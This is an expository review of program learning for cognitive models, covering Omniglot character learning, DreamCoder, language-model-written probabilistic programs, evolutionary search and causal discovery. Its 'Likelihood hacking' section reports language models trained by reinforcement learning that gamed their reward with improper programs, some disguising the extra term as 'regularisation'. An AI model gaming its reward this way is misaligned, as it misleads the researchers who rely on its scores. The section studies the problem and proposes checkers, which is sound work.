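The prototypical network's error ranges from 4 to 30 per cent depending on the version of the task, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version. One network, the attentive recurrent comparator, beat BPL on characters from the same alphabet. It compares two images through a series of glimpses and reached an error of 1.5 per cent, but it trained with four times as many background characters and with randomly distorted images. Lake and colleagues objected that most people learn only one or a few alphabets, so a fair comparison should use less background training.

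The original comparison was uneven in BPL's favour too. The review acknowledges that BPL learned from pen recordings while the networks learned only from images. Nobody can tell from these scores how much of BPL's lead came from the program format and how much from the extra data.

Progress on the other tasks was slower. Several neural generators could draw new examples of a character, but their strokes were indistinct, or the drawings varied too much or too little. None had been tested with human judges, and Lake and colleagues doubted that any would pass. The networks' output was often blurry when they generated new characters in the style of an alphabet. Lake and colleagues expected networks to be able to invent characters freely soon. No new model had attempted all five tasks.

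### Putting networks inside the program

Feinman and Lake's model, first released in 2020 and described in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2021), keeps the outline of BPL's program but replaces much of its content with neural networks. It still draws one stroke at a time, and a hand-coded routine still turns strokes into ink. Before each stroke, one network takes the canvas so far and gives probabilities for where the pen will land. A second network generates the path of the stroke, and a third determines whether the character is finished. The model no longer uses BPL's library of movements or its four kinds of relation.

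BPL treats the shapes of different strokes as largely independent. In real characters they aren't, so characters sampled from BPL's prior look too simple. The new model drops this assumption and lets every stroke depend on everything already on the canvas. The drawback is that a reader can follow the order of steps but not how the networks carry them out.

On the original classification task, the new model had an error rate of 5.7 per cent, or about 23 mistakes compared with BPL's 13. The best purely neural model with the same background alphabets had an error rate of 7.3 per cent. Feinman and Lake credit BPL's remaining lead to its hand-coded relations, which keep strokes properly joined, whereas their own model sometimes joined strokes sloppily. They covered four of the five tasks, leaving out the generation of new characters in the style of an alphabet, and compared the drawings by eye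 without a panel of judges.

They also measured how well the model predicts held-out images. Its negative log-likelihood was at most 0.035 nats per pixel, against 0.050 and 0.078 for two neural generators. The comparison favours their model because its images were 105 pixels wide, while the others' were 52 and 28. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger image, so each one is easier to predict.

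In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), a model of the same kind also predicted the new examples that people produced for another family of visual concepts. It gave held-out responses a considerably higher probability than a purely Bayesian model did, but the version trained on the simplest data was not significantly better than the Bayesian model.

### The five tasks since then

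Classification scores have hardly moved in recent years. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites lowest errors for 20 candidates of 2.4 per cent, from 2018, and 1.3 per cent, from 2022. Researchers now mostly use Omniglot to test other things. *Versatile On-device Adaptation at the Edge* (2026) uses it to compare low-power chips, and reports the best accuracy of any chip with published results. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) merges the background and test characters to study how transformers, the networks behind language models, learn from examples in their input.

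Neural networks have become much better at drawing new examples. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, came closer to human sketches than earlier networks did, but were still worse than people at combining originality with recognisability. *PenGPT* (2026) trains on pen strokes instead of pixels, as the 2019 review had recommended. Its transformer has only 5 million parameters and can write any text in the hand of a writer it was not trained on. This is harder in some ways than copying a single letter, but it doesn't require learning a new symbol from one image.

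*The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), the closest recent evidence on parsing, tests whether people and multimodal language models can work out what someone is writing from the motion of the hand. From visual recordings, people got 85 per cent right for ordinary handwriting and 66 per cent for cursive. All the models did far worse. Several participants said the styles they used themselves were easier to read, which fits the idea that people recognise writing partly by knowing how to produce it.

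*Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) attempts both to recognise and to invent characters without any background alphabets. Its system describes a character as a few overlapping clouds of ink, and creates new characters by training a small neural network on variations of those it is given. Its classification was below the state of the art, and it did not attempt parsing. However, human judges found its new characters broadly indistinguishable from people's drawings. That result weakens the 2015 judge tests as evidence, because a system with no knowledge of pen movements could pass similar ones.

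### Why the method stayed with handwriting

BPL learned from few examples partly because its designers already knew how people write. They supplied the division into strokes and sub-strokes, the type of curve, the four relations, the ink model and the penalty for lifting the pen during search. Lake and colleagues describe the causal knowledge as "prewired". They also list regularities that people see but BPL does not capture, such as parallel lines, symmetry and the optional bar across a 7. Each would need another addition to the program.

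Inference also took a lot of computation. To match an image to one of 20 candidates, BPL refits five programs per candidate in each direction, which comes to 200 optimisations, on top of the search that found the programs. A prototypical network does the same task by processing 21 images once each. BPL's optimisation sometimes failed, and the researchers dropped one of the 50 characters from a judge test for this reason. *Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (2024) reduces the need for search by training networks to propose drawing programs directly. Its method handles most Omniglot characters but may do poorly on very complex ones.

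Photographs would have required a different program. Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning*, note that BPL cannot be applied directly to three-dimensional objects in realistic lighting. A photograph of a bird has no strokes to trace, and its pixels depend on shape, pose, texture, light and background. Photographs also have no equivalent of the pen recordings BPL learned from, which recorded the drawing steps behind thousands of background images. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) sets a comparable task for natural images. A learner sees one photograph of an unfamiliar species and a few of its relatives, and must then recognise other individuals in new poses and from new angles. Feinman and Lake suggest using explicit programs where the process behind the data is well understood and more generic networks elsewhere. They sketched a version for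 three-dimensional objects but did not test it.

In 2013, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum called BPL "a suggestion for the type of structure" that lets people learn from sparse data. They never presented it as a general vision system, and in the 2019 review they repeated that it was not meant as the final word. They wanted to demonstrate three principles: building concepts from parts, modelling the process that causes the data, and using earlier concepts to learn new ones faster. The ablations support the first principle well and the third partly. The second is harder to assess because the classification experiments never removed causal knowledge on its own. The evidence for it is mostly that BPL outperformed networks that had no pen recordings. Feinman and Lake's model also outperformed such networks, but it too learned from the recordings.

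## How programs are found: search, learned libraries and language models

Bayesian program learning needed a search procedure written specifically for pen strokes, because general-purpose methods were slow and got stuck. The same difficulty arises wherever theories are programs, because changing one symbol can turn a good theory into a useless one. A search method therefore mostly has to try programs and see how they score, whereas a neural network's weights can improve through many small steps, with calculus giving the direction of each one.

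There are far too many to try them all. In the small arithmetic language with ten digits, $x$ and four operations, an expression with $n$ operations has $n+1$ places for a digit or $x$. The number of expressions is

$$C_n \times 4^n \times 11^{\,n+1}$$

where $C_n$ is the number of ways to nest the operations (1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on).

| Operations | Expressions | Time at a million per second | Time at one per second |
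|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 484 | half a millisecond | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 42,592 | 0.04 seconds | 12 hours |
| 3 | 4.7 million | 5 seconds | 54 days |
| 4 | 577 million | 10 minutes | 18 years |
| 5 | 76 billion | 21 hours | 2,400 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 160 million years | 160 trillion years |

Many of these expressions are equivalent, such as $x + 2$ and $2 + x$, but removing duplicates only slows the growth. The last column is often more realistic for probabilistic programs, because inference must run before a program has a score. Program B, the theory that people learn the value of each button, uses six operations just to update a value and turn the values into a probability.

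### Filling in a sketch

One way to shrink the search is for a person to write most of the program and leave holes for the computer to fill. Programmers call this a sketch. For the two-button task, it could be:

```
if won[t-1]:  predicted = HOLE
else:         predicted = HOLE
```

If each hole can hold one of four options (the last choice, the other button, L, or R), there are only 16 programs, and a computer can score them all. They include win-stay-lose-shift but not Program B, which has to store values.

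Stanek and Murali apply this approach to data made of trees, such as nested expressions. The user supplies a sketch and a set of example trees. The method first enumerates recursive programs that can produce all the examples, looking for local dependencies such as a node whose label depends on its parent's. It then runs a random search in the style of Metropolis–Hastings, replacing one branch of a program at a time. Both stages rank programs by marginal likelihood, which often takes little computation in their language, Tali. Finally, the method fits the probabilities in the few highest-ranked programs and returns the one that fits best. The resulting program can be very compact. One in their paper generates nested lists from four coin flips, which decide whether to stop at a single symbol, whether to reuse an inherited symbol, which new symbol to pick otherwise, and whether to end the list.

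Stanek and Murali also used the programs they found to generate large amounts of artificial data, and trained a transformer on it before giving it the real examples, which numbered between 10 and 300. On average, the transformer then fitted the real data better than the programs did. The programs had therefore captured useful structure but missed regularities that a network could learn from at most a few hundred examples.

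### Learning a better language

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) describes a system that improves its own programming language as it solves problems. The paper estimates the computation a search needs as roughly breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible options at each step. The system tries to reduce both. It starts with a basic language and typically 100 to 200 related tasks, each with a few examples of what the program should do, and repeats three phases.

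In its wake phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most probable first, and keeps up to five solutions per task. A neural network estimates which functions each task's solution will need.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for code that its solutions have in common and adds it to a library $L$ as new functions. It chooses the library that minimises

$$-\log P(L) - \sum_x \log P(x \mid \rho_x)\,P(\rho_x \mid L)$$

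where $\rho_x$ is the solution to task $x$, rewritten as compactly as the library allows. The first term is the length of the library and the sum covers the length and fit of the solutions, so a new function has to save more code than it adds. For example, one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both contain code that applies some operation to each element, which DreamCoder adds as a function. Finding it meant considering about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting the two programs, which the system stored in a compact structure with a million nodes.

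In the dreaming phase, the network trains on old tasks and on new ones that DreamCoder generates by running random programs from its library. DreamCoder searches for solutions to the new tasks, and the network learns to predict those solutions.

Learning to sort a list shows how the phases build on each other. DreamCoder first learned a function that filters a list, then used it to find the largest element, then the *n*th largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the largest, second largest and so on. The final program has five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. In the original language it would need 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take over 10⁷² years. A larger library gives the search more options at each step, but doubling the options makes a five-call search only 32 times longer, which is far less than the time saved by removing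 27 calls.

On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent before learning and 79.6 per cent after, with ten minutes per problem. Under the competition's more generous limits it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4. In the drawing and tower-building tasks, the full system solved nearly everything, while versions without one of its two sleep phases never solved more than 60 per cent.

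DreamCoder infers its language from the tasks, which also partly answers the objection that code length depends on an arbitrary choice of language. Inferring a language requires many related tasks, including some easy enough to solve at the start. A researcher with one data set on human choices has a single task, so there are no other solutions to share code with. Most of DreamCoder's tasks were also free of noise, so each program was either right or wrong. The exceptions included text patterns such as prices and phone numbers, for which it wrote probabilistic programs. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

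### Language models as proposers

Because language models are trained on a great deal of code and scientific writing, they can write a plausible thirty-line statistical program on the first attempt. The search no longer has to start with short programs and build up to longer ones.

*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) uses a language model to write and revise probabilistic programs, without anyone having to design a domain-specific language first. The input is a data set with a description in English, and optionally a program to start from. In each round, GPT-4 writes several programs in PyMC, a Python library. PyMC fits them by Markov chain Monte Carlo and scores how well each predicts observations left out of the fit. A second call to the language model compares the programs' predictions with the data and writes criticism, which goes into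 the next prompt along with the best programs.

Researchers could also state restrictions in English. In one test on simulated predators and prey, the starting program contained a neural network, and the researchers asked for a version that an ecologist could interpret. One of the resulting programs kept the network but used it only for one named quantity, the time a predator spends handling its prey.

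Smaller language models often write programs that don't run. Kanda and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion weights, and only 10 or 11 per cent of the programs the models wrote unaided produced any posterior samples. *RefineStat* checks each statement as the model writes it, for example that the distribution exists and has the right parameter names, and makes the model rewrite statements that fail. This raised the share to between 45 and 50 per cent. If a finished program fails too many of the seven inference checks, the system has the model write a new likelihood, the part that connects the parameters to the data. After a set number of failures, it has the model write a new prior as well. It returns the program that predicts best among those that pass.

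Kanda and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model using this method against programs written by human experts, the published results of Li and colleagues, and OpenAI's o3. The scores are total log predictive densities in nats, so higher is better.

| Data | Experts | Li and colleagues | Kanda and colleagues | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test coaching in 8 schools | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
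| Growth of 27 dugongs | 22.4 | 23.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Falcon counts, 1964–2003 | −112.6 | −173.1 | −114.3 | −133.3 |
| Infant heart surgery in 12 hospitals | −39.7 | −38.0 | −46.5 | −38.7 |

Language models matched the experts in many of these comparisons, but where they fell short, the gaps are larger than they look. On the dugongs, the small model scored about half a nat per animal below the expert. The falcon row is less certain than the others because Li and colleagues reported −142.2 for the expert program, not −112.6.

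Another task shows why the inference checks matter. An unrefined program scored −21.6, better than the expert's −26.5, but the score was meaningless because the program's chains had not converged. The refined version passed most of the checks but scored −152.3, so refinement removed a misleading result without finding a good theory.

### The evolutionary loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) keep a large population of programs and use a language model to produce variations on the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a generator, which is the language model, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides. When the programs are theories of data, the evaluator has to fit each program's parameters before scoring it:

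```
population = {starting program}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = sample(population, favouring high scores)
    child = language_model(task description, parent, examples)
    parameters = fit(child, training data)
    score = log_likelihood(child, parameters, held-out data)
    if child runs and scores well:
        add child and score to population
return the program with the highest score
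```

If the loop always rewrote the current best program, the population could fill up with near-copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to keep the population varied. One is to divide it into islands that evolve separately. The other, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by properties such as length and complexity and keeps good programs of each kind, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to be kept.

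The loop depends on its evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. The loop depends less on a particular proprietary system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

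When the loop looks for theories of data, such as theories of human choice, it may use held-out data to choose among thousands of programs. Those data then no longer give a fair score for the winner. If a thousand programs are equally good and chance independently shifts each one's score by about 0.01 nats per choice, the winner will look about 0.03 nats per choice better than it is. Researchers therefore need to score the winner on further data that played no part in the search.

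### Likelihood hacking

A program can also get a high score without predicting anything. Most probabilistic languages let a programmer add a number directly to the log-likelihood, which is useful for distributions that the language doesn't provide. Consider this program for one choice between L and R:

```
observe(choice == R, bernoulli(0.5))
score(10)
```

The first line is a coin flip. The second adds 10 to the log-likelihood whatever the person chose, which multiplies the probability by about 22,000. The program therefore assigns both L and R a value of about 11,000, where a probability can be at most 1. Its negative log-likelihood is −9.3 nats, although valid probabilities for a choice can't give a score below zero. Testing on held-out data doesn't detect the problem, because the second line improves the score there too.

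Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, call this likelihood hacking. Let $Z(y)$ be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for a possible data set $y$. The program hacks the likelihood if

$$\sum_y Z(y) \neq 1$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. There are less obvious ways to do it. A program that looks at the choice before predicting it can give probability 1 to whatever happened, so its probabilities for L and R add up to 2.

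To see whether a language model would find such tricks, the researchers trained one with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more frequent. The model wrote PyMC programs to explain three coin flips, and its reward was the log marginal likelihood, which can't exceed zero for a proper program. By the fifth training step in each of two runs, one of the eight programs they checked was improper. The top programs scored between 7 nats and the cap of 20. Some gave the extra term a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation", which could easily fool a human reader.

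Hacks remained rare, with 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other scoring above zero. The prompt had also listed the function for adding to the score among the permitted tools. But a single hack can mislead a search that keeps the highest-scoring program. In a separate regression experiment, a different model with 7 billion weights wrote a Stan program that added its squared errors to its score, so worse predictions raised the score. The program received a reward of 1,842, compared with an average of −2.9.

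The proposed remedy is a restricted language with three rules. A program must predict each data point exactly once, before using it for anything else. It can't add arbitrary numbers to the score. It can't add two distributions together, but it can mix them with weights that sum to one. Karwowski and colleagues proved that every program that obeys these rules defines a proper distribution. In outline, the score is then a product of the form $q(y_1)\,q(y_2 \mid y_1)\cdots$, and each factor sums to one over the possible values of its data point.

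They built checkers based on these rules for PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 hacks in a selected set, as expected, since it bans the function those hacks relied on. In training, 11 of 961 sampled programs were improper in runs without any safeguard, against none of 638 in runs with one. Only 218 of the 638 came from training with the Stan checker, and the rest came from runs in which another language model judged the programs. If improper programs were as common as in the runs without a safeguard, a sample of 218 would contain none about 8 per cent of the time. The measured benefit of the Stan checker is therefore suggestive at best, and the proof is a stronger reason to trust the rules.

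The rules also exclude some legitimate programs. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62 per cent met the rules with little or no change. That figure would rise to about 80 per cent if modellers replaced priors that don't integrate to one and if Stan had a built-in way to mix distributions. When a program predicts a single choice between a few options, a simpler defence is to have it output a probability for each option before it sees the answer, and have the evaluator check that the probabilities sum to one.

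### What a language model adds to the prior

A code-length prior is a rule that the designer states in advance. Anyone can apply it to any program, and it ignores what the program is about. A language model also defines a distribution over programs, which Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, write out as a probabilistic program in its own right. It samples one token (a word or part of a word) after another and then reads the result as code. The probability of a particular text is

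$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_i P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}, \text{prompt})$$

and the probability of a program is the sum over all the texts that express it. Nobody chose these probabilities. They come from the training data, and they change with the wording of the prompt.

Such a prior gives familiar code a high probability, even if the code is long. Suppose a standard passage has 50 symbols, and a code-length prior counts 5 bits for each, or 250 bits in total. If a language model assigns each symbol a probability of 0.95, the passage takes only 3.7 bits. A well-known theory can therefore be more probable than a much shorter one that nobody has published. This weakens the argument that a length penalty would make hidden goals improbable, since code for an agent that plans towards a goal is also common in training data.

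Li and colleagues tested the effect of this background knowledge by removing the descriptions and labels from their data. For the falcon counts, the language model had used logistic growth, a standard theory of populations that rise towards a limit. The real population first declined, which logistic growth can't reproduce. Without the labels, the language model fitted a polynomial, which predicted better. On a simulated version of the data, the score rose from −179 to −136, or about one nat per yearly count. For the surgical data, removing the labels made the results worse. The language model no longer treated the hospitals as related groups, and its score on simulated data fell from −38 to −64.

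The loops of Li and colleagues and of *RefineStat* use the language model's preferences only to propose programs. They then select the program with the best predictive score, regardless of how probable the model considered it. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) also uses those preferences as a prior when it combines programs. It has a language model write many programs for a problem, runs inference on each, and averages the results, giving more weight to programs that explain the data better. A program that the model writes three times as often counts three times as much, so the frequency acts as the prior. This is close to the averaging that Bengio and colleagues want, on a small scale.

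Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, also treat the language model's distribution as the prior, but have the model rewrite the programs over several rounds. Their method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which each particle is a program. They prove that an idealised version approaches the true posterior as the number of programs grows. The proof assumes exact likelihoods and proposals that match the prior. In practice the likelihoods are estimates, and the language model receives feedback on how earlier programs fitted the data, so its later proposals no longer come from a prior.

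A language model may also have been trained on the data, or on a paper that analyses them. Li and colleagues used simulated data partly for this reason. Kanda and colleagues reworded their prompts and got similar results, though they call their memorisation tests limited. A code-length prior can't leak results in this way unless its designer builds them into the programming language. The safest check is to test the final program on data collected after the language model's training ended.

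## How a causal graph states a theory and is learned from data

The programs described so far are scored on how well they predict more data of the same kind. A causal graph also predicts what would happen if someone changed one of its variables. Data collected without making such changes often can't test those predictions, so two graphs that differ in them may have exactly the same score.

### Equations, noise and interventions

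A structural causal model consists of a graph, one equation for each variable, and independent noise terms. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. Bengio's 2026 design uses this form for every statement about the world.

Suppose a survey asks office workers whether they have a backlog of work (X), whether they feel stressed (Y) and whether they sleep badly (Z). One theory is that backlogs cause stress and stress causes bad sleep, or X → Y → Z. Its equations could be:

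```
X = noise_X                       # 1 with probability 0.5
Y = X, flipped if noise_Y is 1    # 1 with probability 0.2
Z = Y, flipped if noise_Z is 1    # 1 with probability 0.2
```

These lines are also a probabilistic program. The graph contains less information than the equations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, because it shows which variables depend on which others but not how. It does imply that the joint probability splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

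$$P(x, y, z) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,P(z \mid y)$$

Among workers who happen to be stressed, 80 per cent have a backlog, because backlogs are the usual cause of stress. If a researcher instead makes randomly chosen workers stressed, perhaps with an unpleasant task, only 50 per cent have a backlog, the same as in the whole workforce. To represent this intervention in the model, the researcher replaces the equation for Y with Y = 1 and leaves the other equations alone, so the factor $P(y \mid x)$ drops out of the product. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the two results as $P(X{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) = 0.8$ and $P(X{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(Y{=}1)) = 0.5$. A randomised drug trial works in the same way, because a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

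The equations can also be used to work out what would have happened to a particular person in different circumstances. If a worker is stressed and sleeps badly, her `noise_Z` must be 0, so according to these equations she would have slept well without the stress. The probabilities alone show only that 20 per cent of unstressed workers sleep badly.

### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Perhaps bad sleep causes stress, which makes people fall behind at work (X ← Y ← Z). Or perhaps stress causes both problems (X ← Y → Z). If each effect still matches its cause 80 per cent of the time, and half of all workers are stressed, both graphs give every combination of answers the same probability as X → Y → Z does. In a typical sample of 100 workers, all three graphs predict 32 who answer yes to everything and 32 who answer no to everything. Their predictions for each mixture of yes and no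 answers are also the same.

The three graphs also imply the same independences. Backlogs and bad sleep are correlated, since 68 per cent of workers with a backlog sleep badly, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. Among stressed workers the correlation disappears, and 80 per cent sleep badly whether or not they have a backlog.

The graph X → Y ← Z implies the opposite pattern. If backlogs and bad sleep are unrelated and either one is enough to cause stress, they are related among stressed workers, because a stressed worker who sleeps well must have a backlog. A variable like Y, with arrows from two unconnected causes, is called a collider. On the survey data, the best-fitting version of this graph scores 0.066 nats per worker worse than the other three graphs, or 6.6 nats for 100 workers. More data would soon rule it out, but the other three would stay tied however much data was added.

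Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. An experiment can distinguish between equivalent graphs, as the percentages below show for the survey.

| Situation | Have a backlog | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who happen to be stressed, any of the three graphs | 80 | 80 |
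| Imposed stress, X → Y → Z | 50 | 80 |
| Imposed stress, X ← Y ← Z | 80 | 50 |
| Imposed stress, X ← Y → Z | 80 | 80 |

If the researcher imposed backlogs instead, stress and bad sleep would rise under X → Y → Z but stay the same under both of the other graphs, so the experiment could not distinguish those two from each other.

Background knowledge can sometimes replace the experiment. If the researcher knows the order in which the variables took their values, and nothing outside the survey affects two of them, the probabilities usually identify a single graph. The shape of the noise can also help. Suppose X is −1 or 1, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also −1 or 1, with equal probabilities. A straight line that predicts Y from X leaves an error equal to the noise, which is independent of X. The best line in the other direction predicts X as Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is −2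 or 2 but −1 or 1 when Y is 0. Because this error depends on Y, the second direction is wrong, provided the true relationship is linear. With bell-shaped noise both directions fit equally well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that linear models of that kind can be narrowed down only to the equivalence class.

### The number of graphs

Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops: one with no arrows, 6 with one, 12 with two and 6 with three. They form 11 equivalence classes. In general, the number of graphs on $n$ variables is

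$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, a_{n-k}, \qquad a_0 = 1$$

where $k$ counts variables with no arrows into them and the alternating signs correct for double counting. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. A computer that scored a million per second would need about 130,000 years to try them all.

### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, rules out connections one at a time. It starts by connecting every pair of variables with an undirected line, as *Causal discovery in high-dimensional, multicollinear datasets* describes. It tests whether each pair is independent and removes the line if so. It then repeats the tests among workers who share a value of one neighbouring variable, then of two, and so on. Whenever it removes a line, it records which variables it held fixed.

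In the survey data, all three pairs are correlated, so the first round removes no lines. In the second round, backlogs and bad sleep are independent once stress is held fixed, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Stress can't be a collider, because holding a collider fixed would create a correlation instead of removing one. The output is X – Y – Z without arrowheads, which stands for the three equivalent graphs.

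If X and Z had been independent from the start, the algorithm would have drawn X → Y ← Z. Finding one collider can also settle the direction of other lines. If a line joins Y to a fourth variable, W, and no line joins X to W, the arrow must run from Y to W. The opposite arrow would make Y a collider between X and W, and the algorithm would already have found that collider.

The guarantee that PC finds the right class assumes that every test gives the right answer. With real samples, one wrong test can affect the whole graph, as *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns. For ten unrelated variables, the first round alone involves 45 tests, and a 5 per cent error rate would leave about two false connections. The original version also removes connections during each round, so its result can depend on the order of the columns in the data file. *Order-independent constraint-based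 causal structure learning* (2012) addresses this problem with PC-stable, a version that removes connections only at the end of each round.

### Searching by score

Greedy equivalence search (GES) gives each graph a score and looks for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which approximates the log marginal likelihood:

$$\log P(D \mid \hat\theta, G) - \tfrac{k}{2} \log n$$

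Here $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameters, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations. GES starts with no connections, repeatedly adds the connection that raises the score most, and stops when no addition raises it further. It then deletes connections in the same way.

For the 100 workers in the survey, connecting backlogs to stress improves the fit by 19.3 nats and incurs a penalty of 2.3 for one extra parameter, so the score rises by 17. Connecting stress to bad sleep raises it by another 17. Connecting backlogs to bad sleep as well would add two parameters without improving the fit. This would lower the score by 4.6, so the search stops.

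Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs, so it doesn't have to choose between graphs with the same score. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) found that searching over classes gave much better estimates than a greedy search over single graphs. It also extends GES to data that include experimental results, which split the classes into smaller ones.

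*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) reports that, with unlimited data, GES finds the true class if no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. It also reports that a fast version has handled a million variables. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) proves that the guarantee of finding the true class holds from any starting class and with any sequence of improving moves, so a researcher with unlimited data could start from a published theory without biasing the answer. The details of the search matter more when data are finite. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) describes an optional phase that reverses arrows, and reports that its own heuristics outperformed GES and its variants in every scenario tested.

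### Hidden causes and cancelling effects

PC and GES assume no hidden common causes. Suppose a new baby disrupts sleep and creates a backlog at work, and the survey doesn't ask about babies. Poor sleep and the backlog are then correlated although neither causes the other, so any arrow the algorithms draw between them is wrong.

Hidden causes also make colliders less informative. If X and Z are independent but become related when Y is held fixed, the only graph without hidden causes that fits is X → Y ← Z. But the same pattern can appear even if neither X nor Z affects Y, when one hidden variable affects both X and Y and another affects both Y and Z. The FCI algorithm, which is related to PC, allows for hidden causes and returns a larger class of graphs.

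The other main assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. Backlogs could worsen sleep by causing stress and improve it by tiring people out. In a linear version, with $N_Y$ and $N_Z$ as noise,

$$Y = X + N_Y, \qquad Z = Y - X + N_Z$$

the two effects cancel and Z has no correlation with X. PC would remove the line between them and return X → Y ← Z, so it would miss one real arrow and reverse another.

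Exact cancellation is extremely unlikely if the strengths of the effects vary freely. But in a finite sample, near-cancellation has the same consequences because it produces a correlation too small to detect. Some violations can be detected because no graph matches the resulting pattern of independences, but the one in the example above can't be detected this way because the wrong graph matches perfectly.

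### Continuous optimisation and the benchmarks that leaked

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search over graphs into a problem that calculus can solve. Their method, NOTEARS, stores the strength of every possible arrow in a table $W$ and adjusts all the strengths at once, much as training adjusts a neural network's weights. The difficulty is to rule out loops. For $d$ variables, they use the condition

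$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W \circ W}\big) - d = 0$$

where $W \circ W$ squares each entry. The matrix exponential adds up the strengths of all closed loops of every length, so $h$ is zero only if there are none. With two variables that affect each other with strengths $a$ and $b$, for example, $h = 2(\cosh(ab) - 1)$, which is zero only if one of the effects is zero. NOTEARS minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the strengths, while pushing $h$ towards zero. Zheng and colleagues reported that it outperformed existing methods.

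Much of the evidence for this came from simulated data, where the true graph is known. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances of the simulated variables revealed the directions of the arrows. An effect usually inherits the variance of its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance tends to rise along the arrows. A method that minimises squared error therefore tends to draw arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones.

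For example, let X have variance 1 and let Y equal X plus noise of variance 1. The graph X → Y leaves a squared error of 1 for X and 1 for Y, a total of 2. The reverse graph leaves 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so the method picks the true direction because its total is lower. If X is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The total is then 101 for the true graph and 52 for the reverse, so the method picks the wrong direction.

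Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, where 0.5 means that variance carries no information about direction. The share averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice. They also wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, and it performed as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. PC, and GES with a suitable score, don't depend on units in this way. The share was only 0.57 in a real data set on protein signalling, so the simulation results were a poor guide to how well a method would work on real measurements.

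Rescaling the finished data does not fully solve the problem. In a chain where every effect has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the correlations between neighbours rise in the direction of the arrows (0.71, 0.82, 0.87 and so on). Rescaling does not change these correlations, so a method could still use them to guess the direction. Some later simulators instead rescale each variable before it affects the next one, which would make every correlation in this chain 0.71 and remove the clue. Reisach and colleagues recommended that future benchmarks report how informative the variances are and include their sorting method as a baseline.

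### Keeping a distribution over graphs

A Bayesian learner calculates a posterior over graphs instead of returning one graph or one class. If all 25 graphs on the survey's three variables are equally probable at first, and the information criterion is used to approximate the marginal likelihood, the data from the 100 workers give each of the three equivalent graphs a probability of about 33 per cent. The six graphs that connect every pair share most of the remaining 2 per cent. A million more survey responses would only bring each of the three closer to exactly a third. But if the researcher imposed stress on 20 workers, and 10 had a backlog and 16 slept badly, X → Y → Z would rise to about 99 per cent of the three graphs' combined probability.

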